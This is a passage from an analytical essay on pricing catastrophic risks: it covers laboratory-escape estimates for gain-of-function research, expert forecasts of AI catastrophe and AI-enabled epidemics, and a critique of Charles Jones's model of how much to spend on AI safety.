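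Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, turned the relative figures into an absolute one. Gryphon knew of no infections at about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but had worked through an example in which three had gone unreported. That is 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year. Klotz multiplied it by 0.03, Gryphon's relative infection risk for SARS laboratories, on the assumption that work on modified bird flu would be equally careful. With 90 million deaths in a pandemic, the expected toll is:

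0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 90 million ≈ 16 deaths per laboratory-year

Klotz thought the true figure was probably 50 times higher, about 820, because an infected worker can start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. This correction seems too large. Gryphon's 2 per cent appears to include the effect of health checks and isolation, which stop infected workers from passing on the virus, and Klotz's correction removes that effect along with the local outbreak step. The estimate again depends mostly on how often a laboratory catches an infection before it spreads.

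### Why the benefits had no number

Gryphon described the benefits only in words. For example, it judged some coronavirus experiments critical for developing animal models and testing drugs, and found that other methods could replace some of the rest. In an earlier presentation on the study's design, Casagrande (2015) said the analysis had to be qualitative because "the benefits are not realized yet". But the risks had not been realized either, since nobody had shown that a modified influenza virus had ever caused a pandemic.

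Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, give a better reason. Analysts can list the steps to an accident and look for data on each, but they can't list the discoveries an experiment might lead to.

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the benefits were easier to judge than this implies, because funders compare research proposals all the time. The relevant benefit is what the risky experiments add beyond what the same money would achieve elsewhere in influenza research. The possibility of unforeseen discoveries doesn't favor either side, since safer experiments may lead to them as well.

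They also argued that the risks and benefits rise and fall together. Fouchier had suggested that viruses adapted to ferrets might spread poorly among people. If that makes three-quarters of the strains harmless to people, the risk falls by three-quarters, but health officials who use the results to spot dangerous viruses in nature will be tracking a harmless one three times out of four. Supporters of the research who lower their estimate of the risk because ferrets are a poor guide to people therefore have to lower their estimate of the benefit too.

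A break-even calculation would have put some bounds on the benefits. By the lowest estimate in the previous section, natural pandemics cause about 240,000 expected deaths a year. If a laboratory-year of this research causes 16 expected deaths, it has to prevent one in 15,000 of a single year's pandemic deaths to break even. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 2,000, it has to prevent one in 120, and at their upper figure of 1.4 million, even preventing every pandemic death that year would not be enough. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because useful knowledge lasts longer than a year. Still, a virologist could judge whether preventing one death in 15,000 is plausible much more easily than they could put a dollar value on the research.

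### Charging the risk to the grant

Farquhar and colleagues proposed to price only the risk. An insurer or a central body would estimate the expected harm from a project, and the laboratory would have to pay that sum as part of the project's cost. Grant committees would then weigh scientific merit against the full cost, as they already do with salaries and equipment. Committees with fixed budgets would also have to consider the safer projects they could fund instead, which is the comparison Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted.

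The public currently bears the cost of accidents. When foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in England in 2007, farmers and the government paid for the damage, and prosecutors could not show that any particular party was negligent.

The table below shows what a laboratory might pay per year. The amounts are based on a value of $1.3 million per death, the world average that Glennerster and colleagues used, because a pandemic would kill people everywhere.

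| Source of the estimate | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 2,000 to 1.4 million | $2.6 billion to $1.8 trillion |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's figures, with his correction | 820 | $1.1 billion |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's figures | 16 | $21 million |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 14 | $18 million |
| Fouchier, assuming 140 million deaths | At most 0.004 | At most $5,500 |

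A typical NIH project grant is worth roughly half a million dollars a year. Fouchier's charge would hardly affect a project of that size, while any of the others would end it. Pricing therefore avoids the need to value the benefits, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the risk, and whoever sets the price would in effect decide whether the research goes ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues hoped that insurers would set the price impartially, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues accepted that the law might have to cap liability, as it does for American nuclear plants. At the probability behind Klotz's figure of 16 deaths, a $10 billion cap would reduce the fair premium from $21 million a year to about $1,800. Only the central body could charge close to the full price for pandemics. It could also cover deliberate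 misuse, where courts would struggle to decide who was liable, but it would be open to political pressure.

Charging for risk could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents. Suppose a laboratory reports its first infection in ten years. If its charge is based on its own record, its estimated infection rate rises from the general average of 0.2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, and its charge rises fiftyfold. Its managers would have a strong reason to blame the illness on something else. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions already hesitated to share data for fear of looking unsafe. They wanted a no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation, which regulators created after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Weeks before the crash, another airline had a near miss from the same cause but warned only its own pilots.

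Farquhar and colleagues suggested leaving recent accidents out of the central analysis or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after one. Either would protect reporting, but would also keep the price from reflecting the best evidence. A better solution might be to price whole categories of research together, which they suggested as a way to reduce paperwork. A fifth infection in the CDC's record would then raise every laboratory's charge by a quarter, and the laboratory that reported it would pay no more than the others. But a careful laboratory would pay as much as a careless one, unless the price also depended on things inspectors can check, such as equipment and training.

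### From the funding pause to the 2025 order

The government has not adopted a price. It first took advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016) drew on Gryphon's results and a separate ethical analysis. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services followed the board's advice, lifted the pause and introduced a framework for reviewing the riskiest projects. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the framework applies to enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

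That is close to the combination Gryphon had singled out, so the study's ranking of risks probably influenced which experiments need a special review. Officials still have to judge whether the benefits justify the risks, and they have no numerical standard for how much risk is too much, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has in its safety goals. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that the lack of absolute figures had left this question open and distracted people from the policy itself. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews so that outsiders could see how it weighed the risks and benefits.

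In May 2024 the White House's science office issued a broader policy for all federal agencies that fund such research. It required institutions to identify risky projects, assess their risks and benefits, and plan how to reduce the risks, but it set no numerical limit either. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, ordering agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the science office had revised or replaced the 2024 policy. He also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Under the order, institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That summer NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

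The order contains no estimate of the probability of an escape. A suspension would be easy to defend at any of the charges in the table except Fouchier's, but the government has never said which estimate it believes. The order gave the science office 120 days to produce a new policy, and the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The suspension has no expiry date, so under the order's terms it continues in 2026 as long as there is no replacement.

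## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe as a substitute for base rates

Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the risk of laboratory accidents by a factor of 40 million, but they could at least argue over the same CDC record. AI catastrophes have no such record, so researchers have asked people to estimate the probability directly. WASH-1400 also relied on judgement, but only for single steps in an accident, while forecasters of AI catastrophe usually give one number for the whole event.

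### The main forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics). Participants had four months to persuade one another, with some money at stake. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's forecasts much. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Even among the AI experts, a quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter at 12 per cent or more.

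The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptical group gave a 0.12 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the concerned group gave 20 per cent. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites the study's figures as 0.1 and 25 per cent. He describes the event as extinction, but the study's definition also included a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

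Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but give them less time to think. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. An analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right needs the mean, which is more than three times the median, to calculate an expected loss. Researchers may not be the right people to ask, however. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

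The newest large set of figures comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a May and June survey of a panel that the Institute surveys regularly. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. The median estimate of the chance by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median estimate was 62 per cent by 2050.

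| Who answered | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
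| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |

The last two rows, from an experiment the Institute ran on members of the public, are the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such figures. When the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median answer fell by a factor of 600,000. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. People asked for a percentage think of numbers between 1 and 100, whereas odds remind them of lotteries.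 Experts may be less suggestible than the public, but this result is a reason to doubt any figure based on a single wording of the question.

### The case against using the figures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore expert forecasts of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works here.

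A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar past cases, as a car insurer does. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists have counted thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would ruin global agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or the behaviour of governments.

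That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a record on ordinary questions can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. With the logarithmic score, a standard measure based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better.

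That number is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so the luck of which questions each one gets affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. About 100,000 would be enough if they answered the same questions, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. Researchers could therefore test whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks in general, though the test would be laborious. They still couldn't test whether someone who is good at forecasting rare bankruptcies and earthquakes is also good at forecasting the end of humanity, so the reference class problem remains.

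Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect forecasts to exaggerate the risk. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited. A forecaster who considers a wide range of probabilities plausible scores best by reporting the mean, which can be far above the median. But reporting the mean does no harm in cost-benefit analysis, which needs the mean.

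Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument is political. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent is a weak reason. This seems right, but it counts equally against a rule that relies on a low forecast and leaves people exposed to a danger. They deliberately set that case aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

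### The forecasters' record so far

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and subject experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found that forecasters had again underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all.

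Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters'. The results weaken that advice for AI, because superforecasters who underestimated progress may also have underestimated the danger. But the results don't vindicate the experts' 3 per cent either. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks. This is the best test yet of whether good forecasters can be trusted about extinction, and it gives no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones.

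Some researchers hope to replace panels of human experts with language models acting as experts. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes checking the models' estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. The same problem applies to the human estimates that might serve as a standard for judging the models.

### The number left behind by a refusal

A regulator who refuses to use any of these figures still has to accept or reject each rule, and either choice implies a judgment about how likely the harm is. For example, rejecting the hypothetical $1 billion testing rule for frontier models as too expensive implies a belief that the yearly probability of an attack is below the break-even point of one in 10,000.

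Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Many good policies meet this standard, but a measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe cannot, so the standard in effect sets the value of preventing one at zero. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay objects that if nobody can forecast the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

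Elster's example of Norway in the year 3000 showed that an implied number can be a poor guide. But a written figure is easier to criticise than an implied one, and an analyst can check whether using one written figure rather than another changes the result.

For some rules it hardly does. Suppose the same $1 billion rule removed a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the regulator counted only the deaths of 340 million Americans at $10 million each. It would break even at a yearly probability of one in 340,000. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, so the rule passes easily on the forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts alike. It fails by a factor of several thousand on the public's one in 30 million. It would also fail if it removed a hundred-thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, and none of the forecasts above says anything about how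 much of the risk a rule would remove. (How much a country should spend at a given probability is a larger calculation, which the economist Charles Jones has attempted.)

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasts of biological risk come closer to what a regulator needs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts them with forecasts of cyberattacks, for which experts can consult decades of incident reports. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so experts must reason about attacks that nobody has carried out.

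For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then how that chance would change under various conditions. The median expert's answers were:

| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
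|---|---|
| None specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The combined safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against users who try to trick them into helping. They would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

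The last two rows give the risk and the reduction, *p* and *r* in the net-benefit formula. The safeguards lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. If the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, worth $1.1 billion at the world-average value of $1.3 million per death, or $8.5 billion at the American value.

Most of the benefit may come from larger epidemics. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals and estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which happens to be the same 0.85-point difference. It equates this increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. With that average, the safeguards would be worth about 90 times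 as much as in the lowest calculation, with the same probabilities.

A regulator would also need to know the probability that AI already enables half of non-experts to make influenza, and the cost of the safeguards. All these benefits assume that it does, so if the probability is only one in ten, the expected benefit is a tenth as large. The cost includes whatever people would have gained from openly released frontier models. This loss could easily exceed the cost of screening DNA orders, so it would be worth asking experts about each safeguard separately.

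Parts of these forecasts have since been tested, with mixed results. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, that would put the chance of an epidemic at about 1.5 per cent.

In the next test, forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating how much AI would help. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 superforecasters and experts before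 the results came out. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI and 12 per cent of those without would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without.

So forecasters expected AI to pass the test later than it did and to help beginners more than it did. An analyst who wanted to correct their estimates of epidemic risk wouldn't know whether to raise or lower them. Before seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents had put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, though a quarter of them said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more. AI had by then passed the virology test, which other forecasters had said would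 raise the chance to 1.5 per cent. The two groups answered slightly different questions, but a fivefold gap suggests that at least one group's estimates were not well thought out.

After learning the trial's results, the respondents lowered their median to 0.2 per cent, and their answers moved closer together. They had also said in advance what would change their minds. The median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. These conditional forecasts may be the most useful part of the exercise, because a regulator could decide now which safeguards to require at 0.7 per cent and then pay for the trial. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the old result is weak evidence about current ones. Building the estimate from the separate steps of an attack would make more of it testable this way.

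### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks a single probability hides the information a regulator most needs. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the three sides you haven't seen.

You know that one of the six sides has a star and two are blank, but you haven't seen the other three. The probability of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the *belief*, and at most 4/6, the *plausibility*. If you have to give a single probability, you might assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones and say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from not having seen the other sides. Thinking more carefully won't help you guess what is on them, but rolling the die more often would.

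These terms come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. An expert divides a total of 1 into evidence for an event (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The formula for probability ignores *I*, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same forecast. Lohn shows this for 25 per cent, the concerned group's figure:

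| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Nearly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

Both experts put the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent, but the first has strong evidence, most of it against a catastrophe, while the second has almost none, with three times as much against as for. Suppose both then learn something that adds 0.002 to their evidence for catastrophe. For the second expert, this amount is subtracted from ignorance. The first has no ignorance left, so it is subtracted from the evidence against. The first expert's probability rises to 25.2 per cent and the second's to 50 per cent. A government that relies on the second expert's estimate should therefore expect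 it to change soon and often.

The two groups in the Institute's study could in theory have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and differed only about the evidence against it. In Lohn's example, both groups have a belief of 0.05 per cent, but the sceptics have far more evidence against catastrophe, so their probability is 0.1 per cent and the concerned group's is 25 per cent. Nobody asked the groups whether this was so, but their discussions suggest that they disagreed about both kinds of evidence. The concerned participants were impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes are usually slow.

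A regulator could compare the belief and the plausibility with a rule's break-even point. Suppose a rule pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is at least 1 per cent. The rule passes on the well-informed expert's figures, because even the belief is 25 times the threshold. If the plausibility were below 1 per cent, the regulator could reject the rule just as confidently. On the nearly ignorant expert's figures, the threshold lies between the belief of 0.1 per cent and the plausibility of 99.7 per cent, so the forecast can't show whether the rule passes. The regulator would do better to fund research that reduces the ignorance, and in the meantime to look for measures cheap enough to pass at 0.1 per cent.

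This approach would probably leave nearly every expensive AI rule in the undecided range, and the regulator would need some other way to choose. Lohn points out that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined experts who contradict each other. The method of combination also matters a great deal. Two experts might be 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined belief is 32 per cent, because each adds evidence that the other lacks. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined figure falls to 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the formula.

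Lohn admits that these numbers are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities, and perhaps harder, because forecasters have less practice with them. The proposal is still worth adopting, since it only requires also asking forecasters how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Their answers would at least show whether a low forecast comes from reassuring evidence or from a habit of giving low numbers to strange events.

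### How quickly the forecasts change

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe depend partly on when AI is expected to reach some level of ability, and in 2026 those expected dates changed within weeks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly updates its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for AI that fully replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

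Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. From this the forecasters calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4 per cent.

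The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), an article in Defense One.

Other forecasters expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, reports that the median expert's date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey came before METR's estimate and used a different definition, but neither difference fully explains the two-decade gap.

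The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress. Ignoring anything in between, an analyst who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance gets a combined risk of about 0.26 per cent. If news like METR's raises that chance to 60 per cent, the risk rises to about 0.63 per cent, 2.4 times as high. The scenario's probability is also easy to get wrong. The Institute misreported one in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, and corrected it after criticism from readers.

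Earlier dates also reduce what a slow rule can achieve. Suppose an agency starts work in December 2026 on a rule that takes three years to write and bring into force. The rule would take effect in December 2029, more than a year before a danger that begins in 2031 but at least a year after one that begins in 2028. In the second case, it would remove none of the early risk. The NRC's accident estimates changed during the two years it spent reconsidering filters. If an agency spent as long on an AI rule, its forecasters might change their estimates several times before it published the first draft.

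## Charles Jones's calculation of what AI safety is worth

A forecast of extinction is only one input to a cost-benefit analysis. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who mainly studies growth, adds the others and calculates what share of its income a country should spend on making an AI catastrophe less likely. His is the fullest analysis of the question. His central assumptions give an answer of 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. That figure appears to depend on a mistake in the units, and correcting it changes the answer to zero. The model is still useful because it shows which inputs the answer depends on.

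### The Covid-19 yardstick

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests a similar effort to reduce it could be worthwhile.

Four per cent of GDP was about $3,400 per American. If that amount prevented the deaths of another 0.3 per cent of the population, each death cost about $1.1 million to prevent, far less than the $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life. In a 2020 paper, Jones and two colleagues calculated that Americans should be willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid all the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

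The comparison is a weak guide to AI. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. Americans also gave up that income when the virus was already killing people, and they knew that staying at home reduced their own chance of catching it. The danger from AI is uncertain, and so is whether spending on safety would reduce it.

Jones's other starting point is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. This is the most that anyone should pay to remove the whole risk, so the calculation also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

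### How the model works

In the model, people live through a period of ten years and decide how much of their income to spend on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or lets them live out their lives. The chance that it kills everyone is:

Risk = *R* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × e^(−*ax*)]

Here *R* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *f* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, *x* is the share of the decade's income that people spend, and *a* measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and it also hurts more, because people have less left to consume. The best level of spending is the point where the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would have been in consumption. Jones writes this condition as:

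*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is the share of income spent on safety divided by the share consumed. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. A value of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income on safety.

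For the full calculation Jones used these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

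So at baseline, spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones gave no weight to future generations. He then varied the inputs one at a time, with these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
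| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Very effective spending lowers the best share because less money is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school, he said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

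### The risk below which nothing is worth spending

Jones's condition also gives the smallest risk at which any spending is worthwhile. The first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if it isn't worth spending, none is. With no spending, the benefit of an extra dollar is *a* × *f* × *R* × *v* dollars, where *v* is the value of life when the risk arrives. Setting this equal to one gives the threshold:

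*R* = 1 / (*a* × *f* × *v*)

If spending a year's GDP, or a tenth of the decade's income, eliminates half the removable risk, *a* is 6.93. Jones reduces the value of life from 180 years' consumption to 135, because an average American aged 40 has forty years left now but will have thirty left in ten years. Discounting at 1 per cent a year reduces it further to 122. The threshold is therefore 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or 0.24 per cent. Jones's rounded version of the formula gives 0.33 per cent.

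But the results fail a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The spending eliminates two-thirds of that risk, which is worth 0.4 of a year's GDP, so the programme costs about four times what it gains. The annual spending also exceeds the 5 to 10 per cent of GDP a year that he first gave as the value of removing the entire risk.

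The reason seems to be that the model measures income in decades but the value of life in years. If one unit of income is ten years' GDP, a life worth 122 years' income is worth 12.2 units, but Jones enters it as 122. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. The baseline figure was also kept in the published version. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give it as around 16 per cent in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which introduces the volume containing Jones's chapter.

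With the units matched, the threshold for spending anything on safety rises tenfold, to a risk of 2.4 per cent. At Jones's baseline risk of 1 per cent, the first dollar spent brings 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year becomes optimal when the risk is about 2.6 per cent, and 15.8 per cent when the risk is 10 per cent. In the simulations, the best amount would be zero in roughly five runs in six, instead of one in three.

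Forecasts fall on both sides of each threshold. The table below converts four forecasts from the previous section to a risk per decade, assuming the same risk every year until 2100, and keeps Jones's other baseline inputs.

| Who gave the forecast | Risk by 2100 | Risk per decade | Best spending, Jones's units | Best spending, units matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |
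| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.4% | 6% of GDP | 0 |
| Concerned group | 20% | 2.9% | 27% of GDP | 2% of GDP |

An analyst who gave the four groups equal weight would use a risk of about 0.8 per cent per decade, which is above Jones's threshold but well below the corrected threshold. People who expect very capable AI within a few years would put more of the risk in the first decade, which could raise their figures several times over.

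### How well the money would work

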